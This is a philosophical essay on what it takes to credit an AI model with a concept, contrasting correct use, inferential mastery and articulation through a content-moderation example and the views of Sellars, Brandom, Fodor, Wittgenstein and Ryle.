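# High and low standards for crediting an AI model with a concept

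## What it means to say that someone has a concept

Concepts are the components of thoughts. A person who thinks that a dog is asleep on the stairs uses the concepts of a dog, of sleep and of stairs, and can reuse them in other thoughts, such as the thought that the dog is old. People use concepts to sort things into kinds, draw conclusions, remember and decide. Having the concept of a dog takes more than having answered some questions about dogs correctly, and philosophers disagree about how much more. On a low standard, having a concept requires only using it correctly, whether or not the user can explain it. On a high standard, it requires understanding the concept's inferential connections, meaning what justifies applying the concept, what follows from applying it, and what applying it rules out. The strictest form also requires being able to state those connections in words.

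Philosophers have argued about what it means to have a concept, first for people and then for infants and animals. The question now comes up for AI models because people give them instructions that contain ordinary concepts, and somebody has to judge whether a model has those concepts or has only given right answers so far.

Philosophers and cognitive scientists disagree about what kind of thing a concept is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005) lists three main options. Most cognitive scientists take concepts to be mental representations, something like words in an inner language, and the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes this as the standard treatment. Philosophers in the tradition of Ludwig Wittgenstein take them to be abilities, so having the concept of a cat might mean being able to tell cats from other things and draw certain inferences about them.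 Others, following Gottlob Frege, take concepts to be abstract objects, the meanings that words express. On Frege's view, "George Orwell" and "Eric Blair" differ in meaning even though they name the same man, which is why a reader can learn something from the sentence that Orwell is Blair. All three views still need an account of what it takes to have a concept, so the dispute between high and low standards arises for each of them.

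Having a concept differs from knowing a word. A French speaker who says *menace* and an English speaker who says "threat" may share a concept, and a child can recognise that an older boy is threatening him before learning any word for it. Some philosophers, including Donald Davidson, have denied that a creature without language has concepts, but even they do not equate a concept with a particular word. A creature can also produce a word reliably with little understanding of it, like the parrot in Robert Brandom's example that squawks "red" at red things.

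Having a concept also differs from having true beliefs. Two people who argue over whether a remark was a threat must both have the concept of a threat, or they would have nothing to argue about, yet at least one of them is wrong. Jerry Fodor (2004), in *Having Concepts*, used this point to argue against the idea that a person's concept of a thing includes everything they believe about it. Practically everybody has some eccentric beliefs about practically everything, so on that idea no two people would share a concept, and nobody could agree or disagree with anybody. A true belief about something is also not enough for having the concept of it. A client can believe correctly, on her lawyer's word, that estoppel will help her case and have almost no idea what estoppel is.

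### A model that removes threats

Suppose a company uses a language model to moderate its discussion site and instructs it to remove posts that threaten a person. The model sorts most posts correctly. For example, it removes "I know where you park, and tomorrow I'm bringing a knife" and leaves up "this heat is killing me". What would show that the model has the concept of a threat? An evaluator (anyone who tests an AI model and reports what the results show about it) needs an answer before writing that the model "understands" the policy.

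How a language model works bears on the answer, and *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) explains the basics. A language model is a neural network, a large set of simple computing units joined by connections of adjustable strength. In pretraining, developers run the network over a huge body of text, often trillions of words, and adjust the connections so that it gets better at predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. In post-training, they adjust it further, using examples of good responses and people's rankings of its outputs, until it reliably carries out instructions. A user then gives the finished model a text called the prompt, which here contains the instruction and one post. The model assigns a probability to each possible next token, the software appends a likely one, and the process repeats on the longer text. This process produces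 the verdict "remove". Nobody has programmed a definition of a threat into the network, so if the model has the concept, it acquired it in training.

The training text is so large that a model may have in effect memorised a right answer, so evaluators test models on new cases. Some closely resemble the training material, while others, called out-of-distribution cases, differ from it systematically, such as threats in the slang of a game that came out last month. If a model does well on familiar posts but badly when the phrasing changes, it was probably relying on a surface pattern. Millière and Buckner also warn against the opposite mistake, which they call the redescription fallacy. This is the argument that a model trained to predict tokens does nothing but predict tokens and therefore cannot reason. The argument fails because the training objective does not fully describe what the system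 can do.

The evaluator can also ask the model why it removed a post. The model generates its reply token by token, just as it generated the verdict. The reply may faithfully describe what produced the verdict, or it may give a reason that people commonly write for deleting posts but that had no bearing on how the model reached the verdict. The evaluator cannot tell which from the wording alone.

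### Conforming to a rule and following it

Applying a concept is much like following a rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) illustrates this with someone who writes 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, following the rule "add 2". Continuing with 12, 14, 16 accords with the rule, but continuing with 13, 19, 20 does not. Likewise, if someone means blue by "blue", calling a US postbox blue accords with that meaning, but calling a ripe tomato blue does not.

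But behaviour can accord with a rule for many reasons. In *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory*, the American philosopher W. V. Quine (1970) distinguished between a rule fitting behaviour and a rule guiding it. A rule fits behaviour whenever it truly describes it, and in that sense falling bodies obey the law of falling bodies. A rule guides behaviour when it is a cause of that behaviour. Quine imagined two grammars of English, one in the old Latin style and one modern, that count exactly the same sentences as well formed. The boys in one Danish school learn English from the Latin-style grammar, and those in another learn it from the modern one. They all end up sounding alike. Both grammars fit the speech of all the boys, but each guides only the boys who learned from it, and neither guides native speakers, who never learned English that way.

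Quine held that a rule guides people only if they know it and can state it. The linguist Noam Chomsky and his followers thought that speakers also heed rules they cannot state. Quine did not rule this out, but he asked what evidence could show that a speaker was tacitly heeding one grammar rather than another that yields the same sentences. He suggested that the evidence might be found in which inferences and transformations of sentences the speaker was disposed to accept.

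The terms *conforming* and *following* mark the same contrast without assuming Quine's strict standard. To conform to a rule is to behave as it requires, for whatever reason. To follow it is to behave that way because one grasps the rule or is guided by it. The high and low standards differ partly on whether following a rule requires being able to state it.

A filter that deleted every post containing "kill", "knife" or "shoot" would agree with the moderation policy on many posts. But it would also delete a recipe that calls for a sharp knife, and it would allow the threat "Lovely children. It would be a shame if they had an accident." Similarly, Fodor points out that someone who has the concept of a barking thing but not the concept of a dog can sort dogs from everything else without error, provided that dogs bark and nothing else does. To find out which concept the person is using, we have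 to ask how they would sort a dog that never barks. Until someone presents such a case, "barking thing" is a rival rule, meaning one that agrees with the intended rule on every case tested so far but differs on others. Saul Kripke turned this possibility into a general puzzle about whether any record of past use can show what rule a person was following, and *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) applies the puzzle to language models. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) argues separately that a machine does not follow the rule of addition just because its outputs match the sums, since following a rule involves a practice in which others can correct the performance and ask for its justification.

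### Three demands and four cases

The low standard requires only correct use, which is the weakest demand. The moderating model meets this standard if it removes threats and leaves other posts alone across a wide enough range of cases, including strange ones. The word filter fails this standard, which is harder to meet than it may sound.

A stronger standard is inferential mastery, the ability to draw and judge the right inferences in practice, though not necessarily to state them as rules. Roughly, a remark can be called a threat if the speaker conveys an intention to harm someone. If it is a threat, the target has some reason to be afraid and the speaker has something to answer for. It is also not a mere warning, such as "the ice won't hold you", which mentions a danger that the speaker has no part in. A model with inferential mastery would stop classifying a remark as a threat if the prompt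 revealed that the author was quoting a film. Because a threat that works is still a threat, the model would continue to classify "pay by Friday or I burn down the shop" as one after learning that the shopkeeper had paid.

Articulation, the strongest demand, means stating in words the rule one follows or the concept's inferential connections. The last paragraph was an attempt to do this for threats. Each demand includes the weaker ones. The phrase "high standard" covers both inferential mastery and articulation, which causes confusion because a person could easily have mastered a concept's inferential connections but be very bad at stating them.

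If we consider only use and explanation, there are four possible cases. If a model sorts the posts correctly and explains the concept correctly, most people would credit it with the concept, unless they have a separate reason to deny concepts to machines. If it does neither, nobody would. The dispute is about the other two cases, in which a model does one but not the other.

Suppose a model sorts posts well but cannot explain how. Its explanation is that it removes posts containing violent words, but its verdicts don't follow that rule. The model has the concept by the low standard but not by the standard of articulation. Whether it meets the standard of inferential mastery is unknown, because nobody has yet checked its inferences. Quine's native speakers are in much the same position with English grammar, which they use well but cannot explain. If being unable to state the rule is enough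 to deny the model the concept, it may be enough to deny them grammatical concepts too.

Strictly speaking, a model that defines a threat very well but misjudges the posts fails all three demands, because each includes correct use. This case matters because examiners often accept a good explanation as proof of the other abilities. Human examples are unusual, but a colour-blind physicist may explain red very well and still fail to pick out red things. Fodor accepted that there may be no fact of the matter about whether such a person has the concept.

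The pattern has been easier to find in language models. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, begin with why exams work on people. People tend to misunderstand a concept in a small number of systematic ways. Someone who thinks that a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few good questions expose the error. They call a minimal set of such questions a keystone. In their notation, an interpretation is a function *f* that marks each possible example or definition of the concept as valid or invalid, and *f*\* is the correct interpretation. A set of questions *S* is a keystone if the only interpretation a human might hold that agrees with *f*\* on all of *S* is *f*\* itself. This guarantee covers only interpretations that humans might hold, so if a model can misinterpret a concept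 in ways that no human would, it can answer every keystone question correctly and still have the concept wrong.

To test this, they asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literary technique, game theory and the psychology of bias. The definitions were correct 94.2% of the time. When a model had defined a concept correctly, it still failed 40% of the tasks that required it to produce or edit an example. When it had to say whether a given example was an instance of the concept, its error score was 0.55 on a scale where guessing scores 1, or a little over a quarter of the answers wrong. GPT-4o explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, failed to follow it when writing, and then classified its own attempt as not rhyming. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the percentages should not be taken to describe current systems. The argument about keystones does not depend on them. A correct definition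 is good evidence of understanding in a person because of the ways people misunderstand concepts, and an evaluator would have to show separately that a given model misunderstands them in similar ways.

### What possession is and what shows it

The last point was about evidence that someone has a concept, which is a separate question from what having a concept is. Colin McGinn offers a comparison that separates the two in *Fodor on Concept Possession*. A paralysed man has legs but cannot walk, so having legs is not the same as being able to walk. One might add that walking is still excellent evidence of having legs. McGinn argues against any view that concepts are abilities, including Fodor's own, since Fodor held that to have the concept of a dog is to be able to think about dogs as such.

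Fodor denied that having a concept consists even partly in being able to sort things or draw inferences. Every triangle is a closed three-sided figure and vice versa, so a person with only the concept of a triangle could sort all possible shapes exactly as a person with only the concept of a closed three-sided figure would. The two people would differ in what they had in mind as they sorted. If he is right, the ability to sort is at most evidence that someone has a concept.

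Defenders of the abilities view reply that any explanation of why a mental item, such as an image or an inner word, stands for triangles must eventually mention what the person does with it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces this reply to Wittgenstein and Michael Dummett. On this view, having the concept consists in being able to sort and infer. However, a test only samples that ability, and a performance can fail for unrelated reasons. If the moderation software cuts off each post after fifty words, for example, the model will miss any threats after that point, whatever concepts it has.

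People can set one standard for having a concept and another for the evidence that someone has it. Someone who holds the low standard, on which sorting cases correctly is enough, can still ask a model for explanations in case the test set was too easy. A person who thinks that having a concept also requires being able to reason with it can still accept correct sorting of threats as good evidence in an adult human, because adults who can recognise threats can nearly always reason about them too.

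How strong the evidence must be is another question. The encyclopedia describes Davidson as applying a "very high standard" to animals because he in effect wanted proof that an attribution was correct. Most philosophers who credit animals with concepts are satisfied if concepts best explain the data. Davidson's is a high standard of proof, and a person can insist on it while holding any view about what having a concept requires, including the low one.

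If the moderating model removes every open threat but misses the veiled ones, it may have only the narrower concept of an announcement of violence. Or it may have the concept of a threat but lack the background knowledge that makes "lovely children" sinister when it comes from a stranger with a grudge. The number of errors is the same in both cases. To tell them apart, an evaluator could put the missing background into the prompt and see whether the verdict changes.

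## The high standard requires a grasp of reasons and consequences

Suppose someone trains a parrot to squawk "That's red" whenever it sees something red, and the parrot never makes a mistake. The American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars and his former colleague Robert Brandom hold that the parrot still does not have the concept of red, and their account of what it lacks is the usual starting point for a high standard. In *Inferentialism, Normative Pragmatism, and Metalinguistic Expressivism*, Brandom (2018) says that the parrot does not know that red things are coloured or that they cannot be wholly green, and that the noise has no significance for the parrot.

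### What the parrot lacks

Many things in nature respond reliably to their surroundings without having concepts. Iron rusts in some surroundings and not in others, so in a thin sense it sorts them into kinds, but nobody thinks that iron has the concept of damp. Counting only learned responses would exclude iron but not the parrot, which had to learn its squawk. Brandom thinks that the ability to pick out complicated combinations of features is not enough either, and he calls it the mastery of compound labels. If he is right, a trained network's ability to detect intricate patterns does not by itself show that the network has concepts.

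He supports this with an invented word. With a wand whose handle lights up whenever you point it at something "grivey", you could discover that doorknobs and cats are grivey, while window shades and dogs are not. You could then apply the word to anything without error, yet have no idea what you had found out about the cat. In an attic full of boxes with red, yellow and green stickers, you at first know only that the boxes with red stickers have something in common. Then the owner explains that she put red on the boxes to throw away, green on the ones to keep and yellow on the ones she has yet to sort. You now know what follows from each sticker, and this turns the sticker from a label into a description. In Sellars's phrase, descriptive words "locate these objects in a space of implications".

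The British philosopher Michael Dummett made the more general point that an expression has both circumstances in which it is appropriate to apply it and consequences of applying it. Two expressions can share the circumstances and differ in the consequences. Brandom compares "I will write a book about Hegel" with "I foresee that I will write a book about Hegel". Anyone in a position to assert one is in a position to assert the other. But only the first implies that lightning will not strike the speaker dead this afternoon, since the second just reports what he now expects. Someone who had learned only when to say each sentence could not tell them apart.

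Suppose the moderating model produces the verdict "remove" for every threat. The software then deletes the post, and the company may warn its author, but only because people arranged for these things to follow from the verdict. When we hear the parrot and conclude that there is something red in the room, we are using the parrot as we would use a photocell, and the inference is ours. The same could be true of the moderating model, however accurate it is. We would have to find out whether the model itself connects the verdict with anything else, for example whether it treats the fact that a post is a threat as a reason to advise the target to be careful.

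Brandom allows people who want to credit infants, animals or computer programs with concepts to call reliable labels concepts. But he says they must not then draw the conclusions that would be appropriate if the labeller had a descriptive concept. I think this position is stronger than a ruling about the word would be. If an evaluator reports that a model has the concept of a threat, readers will expect the model to cope when the question changes from "is this a threat?" to "who is in danger?", but accurate labelling gives them no reason to expect this.

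The parrot example shows that reliable naming is not enough for having a concept, but it leaves open whether correct use of the word in general would be. The parrot makes one noise in one kind of situation. It never says what colour blood is or denies that grass is red, so a defender of the low standard can reply that the parrot hasn't mastered the correct use of the word either, only a small part of it.

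### What follows from calling something a threat

The connections that the parrot lacks are mostly what Sellars called *material inferences*, which are good because of what their ordinary, non-logical words mean. An example is "Dan told Maria that he would burn down her shop unless she paid him, so Dan threatened Maria." This inference becomes bad if we replace "threatened" with "thanked". A formally valid inference, such as "Dan threatened Maria and Maria paid, so Maria paid", stays good whatever names and verbs we substitute, as long as we replace each word the same way throughout.

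Sellars argued in *Inference and Meaning* (1953) that we need not treat material inferences as formally valid inferences with a missing premise. A logician could make the first inference formally valid by adding the premise that anyone who says such a thing is making a threat. However, people who reason well about threats seldom have such a premise in mind, and when they try to write one down it usually turns out to be false. Dan might have been rehearsing a play, for example. Adding that fact would undermine the original inference, as new facts can do to material inferences but never to formally valid ones.

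Brandom describes the use of concepts in terms of the *commitments* that speakers take on, and are responsible for, when they make claims. If Priya, a human moderator, says that Dan's post was a threat, she is committed to the claims that Dan conveyed an intention to harm somebody and that he is accountable for it, whether or not she thought of either. If she then says that the post had nothing to do with harm of any sort, a colleague can fairly object that she is contradicting herself.

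*Entitlement* is the right to a commitment. Priya has it if she read the post and saw nothing to suggest it was a quotation, or if a colleague she has reason to trust read it and told her. If she guessed from Dan's username, she is committed to her claim without being entitled to it. Other people can always ask what entitles her, and a person who grasps the concept knows roughly what would count as an answer, such as "He said what he would do and when" but not "The post was long."

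Two claims are *incompatible* when commitment to one rules out entitlement to the other. "Dan's post was a threat" is incompatible with "Dan's post was purely a recipe". It is compatible with "Maria laughed" and with "Dan never intended to do it", because an empty threat is still a threat. A moderator who treated Maria's laughter as proof that the post was not a threat would be mistaken about what a threat is, even if she sorted nearly all posts correctly.

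Brandom also distinguishes inferences that pass on commitment from those that pass on only entitlement. Anyone committed to the claim that Dan threatened Maria is also committed to the claim that he communicated with somebody. Priya's claim entitles her to expect that Maria will avoid Dan for a while, but if she learned that the two of them run a business together, she could give up that expectation without giving up the claim. Treating every usual consequence as a strict one would be a misunderstanding too, so a test of inferential mastery should include both kinds of inference.

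The consequences that belong to a concept are those that follow from what someone says, not from the fact that they said it. If John reports that a traffic light is red, we can infer that traffic should stop and that John could see the light. As Brandom points out, only the first follows from what John said. The light could have been red with nobody looking, so the second follows from his saying it. Similarly, Priya's statement that Dan's post is a threat is evidence that she has read the post, but her having read it is not part of the concept of a threat.

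### Sellars on behaviour that a pattern governs

Words used above, such as "correct", "entitled" and "may not", suggest rules, but people cannot acquire a first language by obeying rules. *Some Reflections on Language Games* (Sellars, 1954) shows that a regress threatens the plausible claim that learning a language is learning to obey the rules for its expressions. To obey a rule, in the full sense, is to act with the intention of doing what it demands, so a learner must already understand the rule. The rule is about words, so she needs some way of representing words and what one may do with them. If that is a further language, she had to learn its rules first, and so on without end.

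One response is that the learner merely conforms to the rules and never obeys them. Sellars thought this conceded too much. Falling chalk conforms to a law, but its fall can't be incorrect. He wanted something between conforming and obeying, which he called *pattern-governed behaviour*. In a 1974 passage quoted in Waggish's *Sellars on Following a Rule*, he defined it roughly as behaviour that exhibits a pattern because the tendency to produce it has been "selectively reinforced" and contrary tendencies have died out, not because the creature intends the pattern. One of his examples was the honeybee's dance. Each wiggle occurs because of its place in the whole dance, since natural selection favoured bees that danced this way, but no bee has to have the dance in mind.

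Parents play the role for children that natural selection plays for bees. When a child says "he threatened me" about an accident in the playground, her father tells her that the boy just bumped into her. When she says it about a boy who promised to break her bicycle, her father takes her seriously and asks what the boy wanted. He knows what people ought to say in these cases, but she need not. Sellars allowed for this by distinguishing two kinds of rule. Some rules are about what somebody ought to do, and a person must grasp them to obey them. Others are about how things ought to be. For example, a clock ought to strike on the hour, and people ought to feel sympathy for the bereaved, although a clock doesn't decide to strike and nobody can feel sympathy on command. A rule of the second kind can apply to the child before she can understand any rule, and it requires the adults to bring her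 to speak as she should. Later she will be able to understand such rules and teach them herself.

The parrot's squawk is pattern-governed too, since its trainer reinforced it. Being pattern-governed therefore isn't enough for having a concept, and the difference between the child and the parrot must lie in which patterns they have acquired. Sellars distinguished three kinds of pattern: going from seeing something to saying something, from one statement to another, and from a statement to an action. The parrot has a single pattern of the first kind, while the child has all three kinds, because she goes from "he threatened me" to "he wants something" and to keeping away from the boy. A language model's post-training also fits the wording of Sellars's definition fairly well, and again one would have to ask which patterns it has established.

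This account needs to specify the patterns, but Gauker (2025) complains that Sellars explains meaning by rule-governed moves and transitions without clearly explaining what these are. That is a serious gap if we want to use the account as a test, because we can't say how many inferences a speaker has mastered until we know how inferences differ from other transitions. For example, hearing "threat" may make somebody think of knives, which is a transition from one word to another but not an inference.

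### Regulism, regularism and the regress

Sellars had asked how anyone could learn to speak. In *Making It Explicit* (1994), Brandom asks more generally what it is for any use of a concept to be correct or incorrect, and he rejects two answers.

He calls the first *regulism*, the view that an action is correct only because it follows an explicit rule, one that somebody could read out. Suppose Priya wants to know why it is correct to remove the post "Lovely children. It would be a shame if they had an accident." Her manager gives her the rule that she should remove any post that conveys an intention to harm someone. Priya may still misjudge whether this post conveys such an intention. If correctness always comes from an explicit rule, there must be a second rule for applying the phrase "conveys an intention to harm". Perhaps a post conveys an intention if a reasonable reader would take it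 that way. Then she needs a third rule for deciding who is reasonable. Every rule contains words that somebody could misapply, so no list of rules, however long, is enough to make a removal correct.

Wittgenstein usually gets the credit for this point, but Griffin (2018), in *Brandom and the brutes*, credits Lewis Carroll, as Brandom does. In Carroll's 1895 version, a tortoise accepts the premises of a simple argument and accepts that if they are true, the conclusion must be true. He still refuses to draw the conclusion, and asks Achilles to write down his latest admission as another premise. Achilles keeps adding premises, but the tortoise never reaches the conclusion, because at some point a person has to make the inference instead of accepting another statement about it. Gilbert Ryle used a related regress to argue against the idea that skilled action always begins with thinking of a rule.

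The regress shows that rules cannot be the source of all correctness. Explicit rules are still useful, and Priya will do her job better for having read the policy. A regulist could try to stop the regress with a rule so simple that people apply it automatically, without interpreting it. But responding automatically does not make a response correct. The regulist needs a reason to call it correct, and if his reason is that people regularly respond that way, he has moved to the second answer.

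This is *regularism*, the view that being correct is nothing more than fitting a regularity in what people do. It doesn't start a regress, because nobody has to state or interpret anything. But it has trouble making sense of mistakes. Suppose Priya has removed a hundred threats in a row, and then leaves up one from a friend. She has broken the regularity "Priya removes threats" but kept to "Priya removes threats from people she doesn't like", which fits her whole record. Any series of actions fits many regularities, and whatever she does next will fit some of them. Whether she made a mistake therefore depends on which regularity counts. The regularist can't say that the correct one counts, because correctness is what he set out to explain. Using the whole community's behaviour instead of Priya's doesn't help much. That behaviour also fits many regularities, and the community could never be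 mistaken about threats as a whole, though communities surely can be.

Brandom's alternative is that norms exist in practice before anyone states them. People treat actions as right or wrong by objecting, asking for reasons, withdrawing claims they cannot support, and no longer believing someone who gets things wrong too often. When Priya's colleague restores a post she removed and Priya accepts the correction, they are applying a standard that neither may have put into words. One objection is that this is regularism again, now about people's corrections instead of their first actions. Brandom replies that a correction can itself be incorrect, and that there is no level at which we find only regularities and no norms. His account therefore does not explain norms in terms of something else, and a reader who wants such an explanation still has to find one that avoids both the regress and the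 problem about mistakes.

### What stating the connections adds

The regress counts against making articulation the basic form of understanding. Suppose that Priya had the concept of a threat only if she could state its inferential connections. She would have to state them using other concepts, such as intention and harm, and by the same standard she would have those concepts only if she could state *their* connections. Unless she simply knew how to use some concepts, she could not have any. So Brandom holds that to understand what people say, we must be able to distinguish "in practice what follows from what", which he calls a kind of know-how. In this report's terms, he requires inferential mastery.

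He does require that the mastery belong to a practice in which people ask for reasons and give them. This differs from the demand for articulation, though the two are easy to confuse. Priya gives a reason when she says, "It's a threat, because he told her what would happen on Friday," but she doesn't say what makes that a good reason. To state the connection, she would have to say something like "If a person tells someone that he will harm her unless she pays, he has threatened her."

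According to Brandom, the purpose of words such as "if" and "not" is to let us say what we could previously only do. Moderators without these words could still infer that Dan threatened Maria, and could object when a colleague failed to, but they could not discuss the inference itself. Once someone says "if a post frightens its reader, it's a threat", someone else can reply that a letter from a doctor may frighten its reader too. The moderators can then correct the principle instead of arguing about one post after another, which is a large practical advantage. But they can correct it only because they could already tell that the doctor's letter was not a threat.

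These words also let people consider a claim without making it. Priya can say "if this is a threat, we should call the police" and leave open whether it is. Brandom describes a creature that understands "If the red light is on, then there is a biscuit in the drawer" and does not go straight to the drawer. Because it has separated what a claim says from the act of making it, it is on the third of his four grades of concept, above labels and descriptions. Concepts of the fourth grade depend on a pattern running through a sentence. For example, to apply a policy against threatening anyone who has reported you, Priya needs to notice that the person who made the threat is the same person the target reported, not just that there was a threat and a report. Each grade presupposes the ones below it. Brandom insists that this is a claim about what could count as having such a concept, not a finding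 about the order in which children learn.

It is hard to find anyone who defends the strict articulation demand as a condition on having a concept. The closest Sellars comes is a sentence, reproduced in Brandom's *Some Sellars Quotes*, in which he says that calling a state knowledge places it in a space "of justifying and being able to justify what one says". But he is writing about knowledge, and he requires only that people can justify what they have said. An ordinary reason like Priya's may be enough for that. Quine held that a rule guides people only if they can state it, but he was writing about rules of grammar. In Plato's *Laches*, Socrates gets a general to agree that if they know what courage is, they must be able to say what it is, and the general then fails to do so. Peter Geach considered the assumption behind such questions a fallacy, since people often know that a thing is of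 a certain kind without being able to define the kind.

Griffin suspects that a weaker form of the demand survives in Brandom. He calls Brandom's position "regulism in principle" because it requires that people could make what they do explicit in assertions, even if nobody has. The charge is partly right, since people who share a practice of giving reasons in language could come to state their principles, and Brandom gives this possibility great weight. But the requirement applies to the kind of practice, so it does not imply that a moderator who cannot define a threat lacks the concept. Nor does Brandom's position support failing a model for a poor definition alone.

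### Do any two people share a concept?

If a concept's inferential connections make it the concept it is, we have to ask which connections count. Suppose they all do. A lawyer infers from "Dan threatened Maria" that Dan has probably committed an offence under a particular statute. Maria has never heard of the statute and doesn't make this inference. The lawyer's concept of a threat then differs from Maria's, so when she says that Dan threatened her and the lawyer says that he didn't, they are not disagreeing. Fodor's point that eccentric beliefs would leave no two people with the same concept applies equally to inferences. He and Ernest Lepore used it against theories of this kind, which philosophers call *holist*.

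An obvious reply is to count only the inferences that belong to the meaning of the word. This would include the inference from a threat to a conveyed intention to harm and exclude the inference to the statute, but it is unclear whether it would include the inference to the target's having some reason to be afraid. Quine argued that there is no principled way to separate what is true in virtue of meaning from what everybody happens to believe, and inferentialists, who have mostly accepted his argument, cannot easily rely on that separation. Others say that two people's concepts need only be similar. Fodor and Lepore answered that we measure this similarity by counting shared inferences, and that two people can share an inference only if they share the concepts in it.

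Brandom relies instead on the difference between the inferences people make and those that are correct. When Maria says that Dan threatened her, her commitments don't depend only on what she would infer. If threats of this sort are offences where she lives, her claim implies that Dan has committed one, and the lawyer can point this out to her. Both women are bound by the same norms, though they have mastered different parts of them, so they can understand each other without being ready to make the same inferences. The lawyer has to keep track of what Maria thinks follows from her words and what the lawyer herself thinks follows, as people with different beliefs do seem to do in conversation.

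This is the best of the three replies, but it has a drawback. If there are more correct inferences than any one person has mastered, nobody's mastery is complete, and anyone setting a high standard has to decide how much is enough. I don't see how to do that exactly, but the standard can treat some failures as much worse than others. Someone who doesn't know the statute has a gap in her knowledge of the law, whereas someone who thinks that once the victim pays, there was never a threat is badly confused about threats. A sensible test of inferential mastery would focus on inferences that nearly all competent people make. Griffin is more relaxed about the matter. He says there are many concepts of a bone, and that anyone who insists on knowing how many should first explain how to count them.

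### Inference without language

Griffin accepts that concepts depend on inference, but he disputes the claim that only creatures with language can make the inferences that matter. He cites experiments in which great apes appear to reason by exclusion, inferring where food is from where it is not. Work on young children who do not yet talk much raises a similar question. Griffin admits that researchers largely disagree about how to interpret the animal experiments, but he says they agree that a simple link from stimulus to response cannot explain them.

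Griffin also finds a gap in Brandom's argument. Brandom says that the linguistic practices of giving and asking for reasons *suffice* to give people's states and utterances content. Even if they do, it doesn't follow that they are *necessary*. Griffin also objects that Brandom treats what we need in order to attribute a state as what a creature needs in order to be in it. We need language to say that an ape believes there is food in the left-hand box, but it takes another argument to show that the ape needs language to believe it.

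Brandom's reply draws on his account of commitment. An ape that searches the wrong box goes hungry, but on this account it hasn't made a mistake in reasoning of the kind Priya makes if she calls a post a threat and denies that it has anything to do with harm. Priya's colleagues can hold her to what she said, whereas nobody holds the ape to anything. Brandom therefore grants animals practical intelligence but reserves what he calls discursive intentionality for creatures that can take on commitments. Griffin thinks this phrase is a Trojan horse, because it sounds as though it covers only those who can talk about their beliefs but turns out to cover everyone who has beliefs at all. In his 2018 lectures, Brandom is more cautious about where the line falls. He says we do not yet know which animals can get from labels to descriptions, and asks whether anyone has tried to teach a primate to use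 conditionals.

I think Griffin is right about the parrot, the wand and the boxes. A grasp of consequences was missing in each case, but the examples don't show that the consequences have to be put into words. The case for requiring language rests on Brandom's account of norms, and a reader can accept the demand for inferential mastery while doubting that account. Davidson's argument for tying thought to language does not depend on it. If one rejects the social part of Brandom's theory, the high standard survives in a form that animals might meet for some concepts, and whether an AI model can hold commitments becomes a separate question.

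Even so, language greatly affects which concepts a creature could have. Griffin allows that his dog, lacking language, misses many inferences about rabbits and therefore cannot have many of the beliefs about rabbits that people have. He denies only that the dog must master logical operations to believe that a rabbit is in a certain place, and remarks that many humans would struggle to meet that requirement. A dog that backs away from a growl has grasped something about what is likely to happen next. It would be much harder to show that the dog could distinguish an empty threat from a warning, or could regard a growl as a threat after the danger had passed.

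## The low standard requires only correct use

Most people who can tell a threat from a warning would struggle to explain the difference. They still meet the low standard for having both concepts, which requires only correct use. Philosophers have supported something like this standard with two kinds of argument. Some argue that understanding is an ability, which people show by using a word rather than explaining it. Others argue that having a concept does not require accepting any particular inference, even the most obvious one. One can accept either view without the other. Dummett thought that understanding is an ability but that it includes drawing inferences, while Fodor thought that having a concept requires neither inferring nor sorting.

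### Understanding as an ability

In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Wittgenstein imagines a man watching someone write down the numbers 1, 5, 11, 19, 29. Suddenly the man says he can continue the series. Perhaps he has thought of the formula *n*² + *n* − 1, which gives 41 as the sixth number. Perhaps he has noticed that the gaps are 4, 6, 8 and 10, so the next should be 12, which also gives 41. Or perhaps he just writes 41 without thinking of anything in particular.

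Wittgenstein argued that the man's understanding doesn't consist in any of these events. Someone could think of the formula without knowing how to apply it, and many people continue a series without one. He therefore compared the word "understands" with "can", and said that to understand a language is to have mastered a technique. People use a technique again and again, so writing 41 once by luck would not count as understanding.

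Suppose we ask the man why he wrote 41. He says that he added 12, and that he did so because the gap grows by 2 each time. If we then ask why going from 10 to 12 counts as growing by 2, he will probably have nothing to add. Wittgenstein said that at this point a person follows the rule "blindly". He did not mean that the man is careless or that whatever he writes is right, since 40 would still be a mistake. He meant that the man does not choose between interpretations of the rule before acting on it. (Kripke, who drew a sceptical puzzle from the same passages, used blindness as a metaphor for something worse, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as an unjustified leap in the dark.)

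Everyone runs out of reasons eventually, so running out of them doesn't show that a person fails to understand. This counts against the demand that people articulate their reasons. But it doesn't show that someone who could never give a reason for anything would understand, and the man in the example gave two reasons before he stopped.

Ryle (1945), in *Knowing How and Knowing That*, attacked the doctrine that a practical activity is intelligent only because the person doing it also considers propositions. Suppose that Priya, the human moderator, can judge a post intelligently only if she first considers the policy. She might consider it badly, for example by picking out an irrelevant clause about spam. By the same doctrine, to consider the policy intelligently she must first consider which clauses are relevant, and she must do that intelligently too. The regress never ends, so she would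 never get to judge the post. Brandom's regress of rules is similar, but it concerns what makes the application of a rule correct, whereas Ryle's concerns what makes an action intelligent.

Ryle concluded that knowing how is logically prior to knowing that. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Gilbert Ryle*, he meant by "knowing how" the ability to act intelligently without considering recipes or other instructions. The philosophers Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson objected in 2001 that people can act on what they know without considering it, as when someone who knows that turning the knob opens the door just turns the knob. If they are right, Priya may still know a rule even though the regress shows that she need not consult one. According to the encyclopedia, appealing to mental states of this kind begs the question against Ryle. On either view, Priya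 does not need to be able to state the rule.

But Ryle, the best-known defender of know-how, did not think that reliable performance was enough. In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), he remarked that a well-regulated clock keeps good time and a well-drilled circus seal performs its tricks flawlessly, yet nobody calls either of them intelligent. He also described a boy who learns chess by watching others play, without ever hearing the rules. Ryle would say that the boy knows how to play if he makes permitted moves, avoids forbidden ones and protests when his opponent makes one. Unlike the clock and the seal, the boy applies the rules to other people's moves as well as his own.

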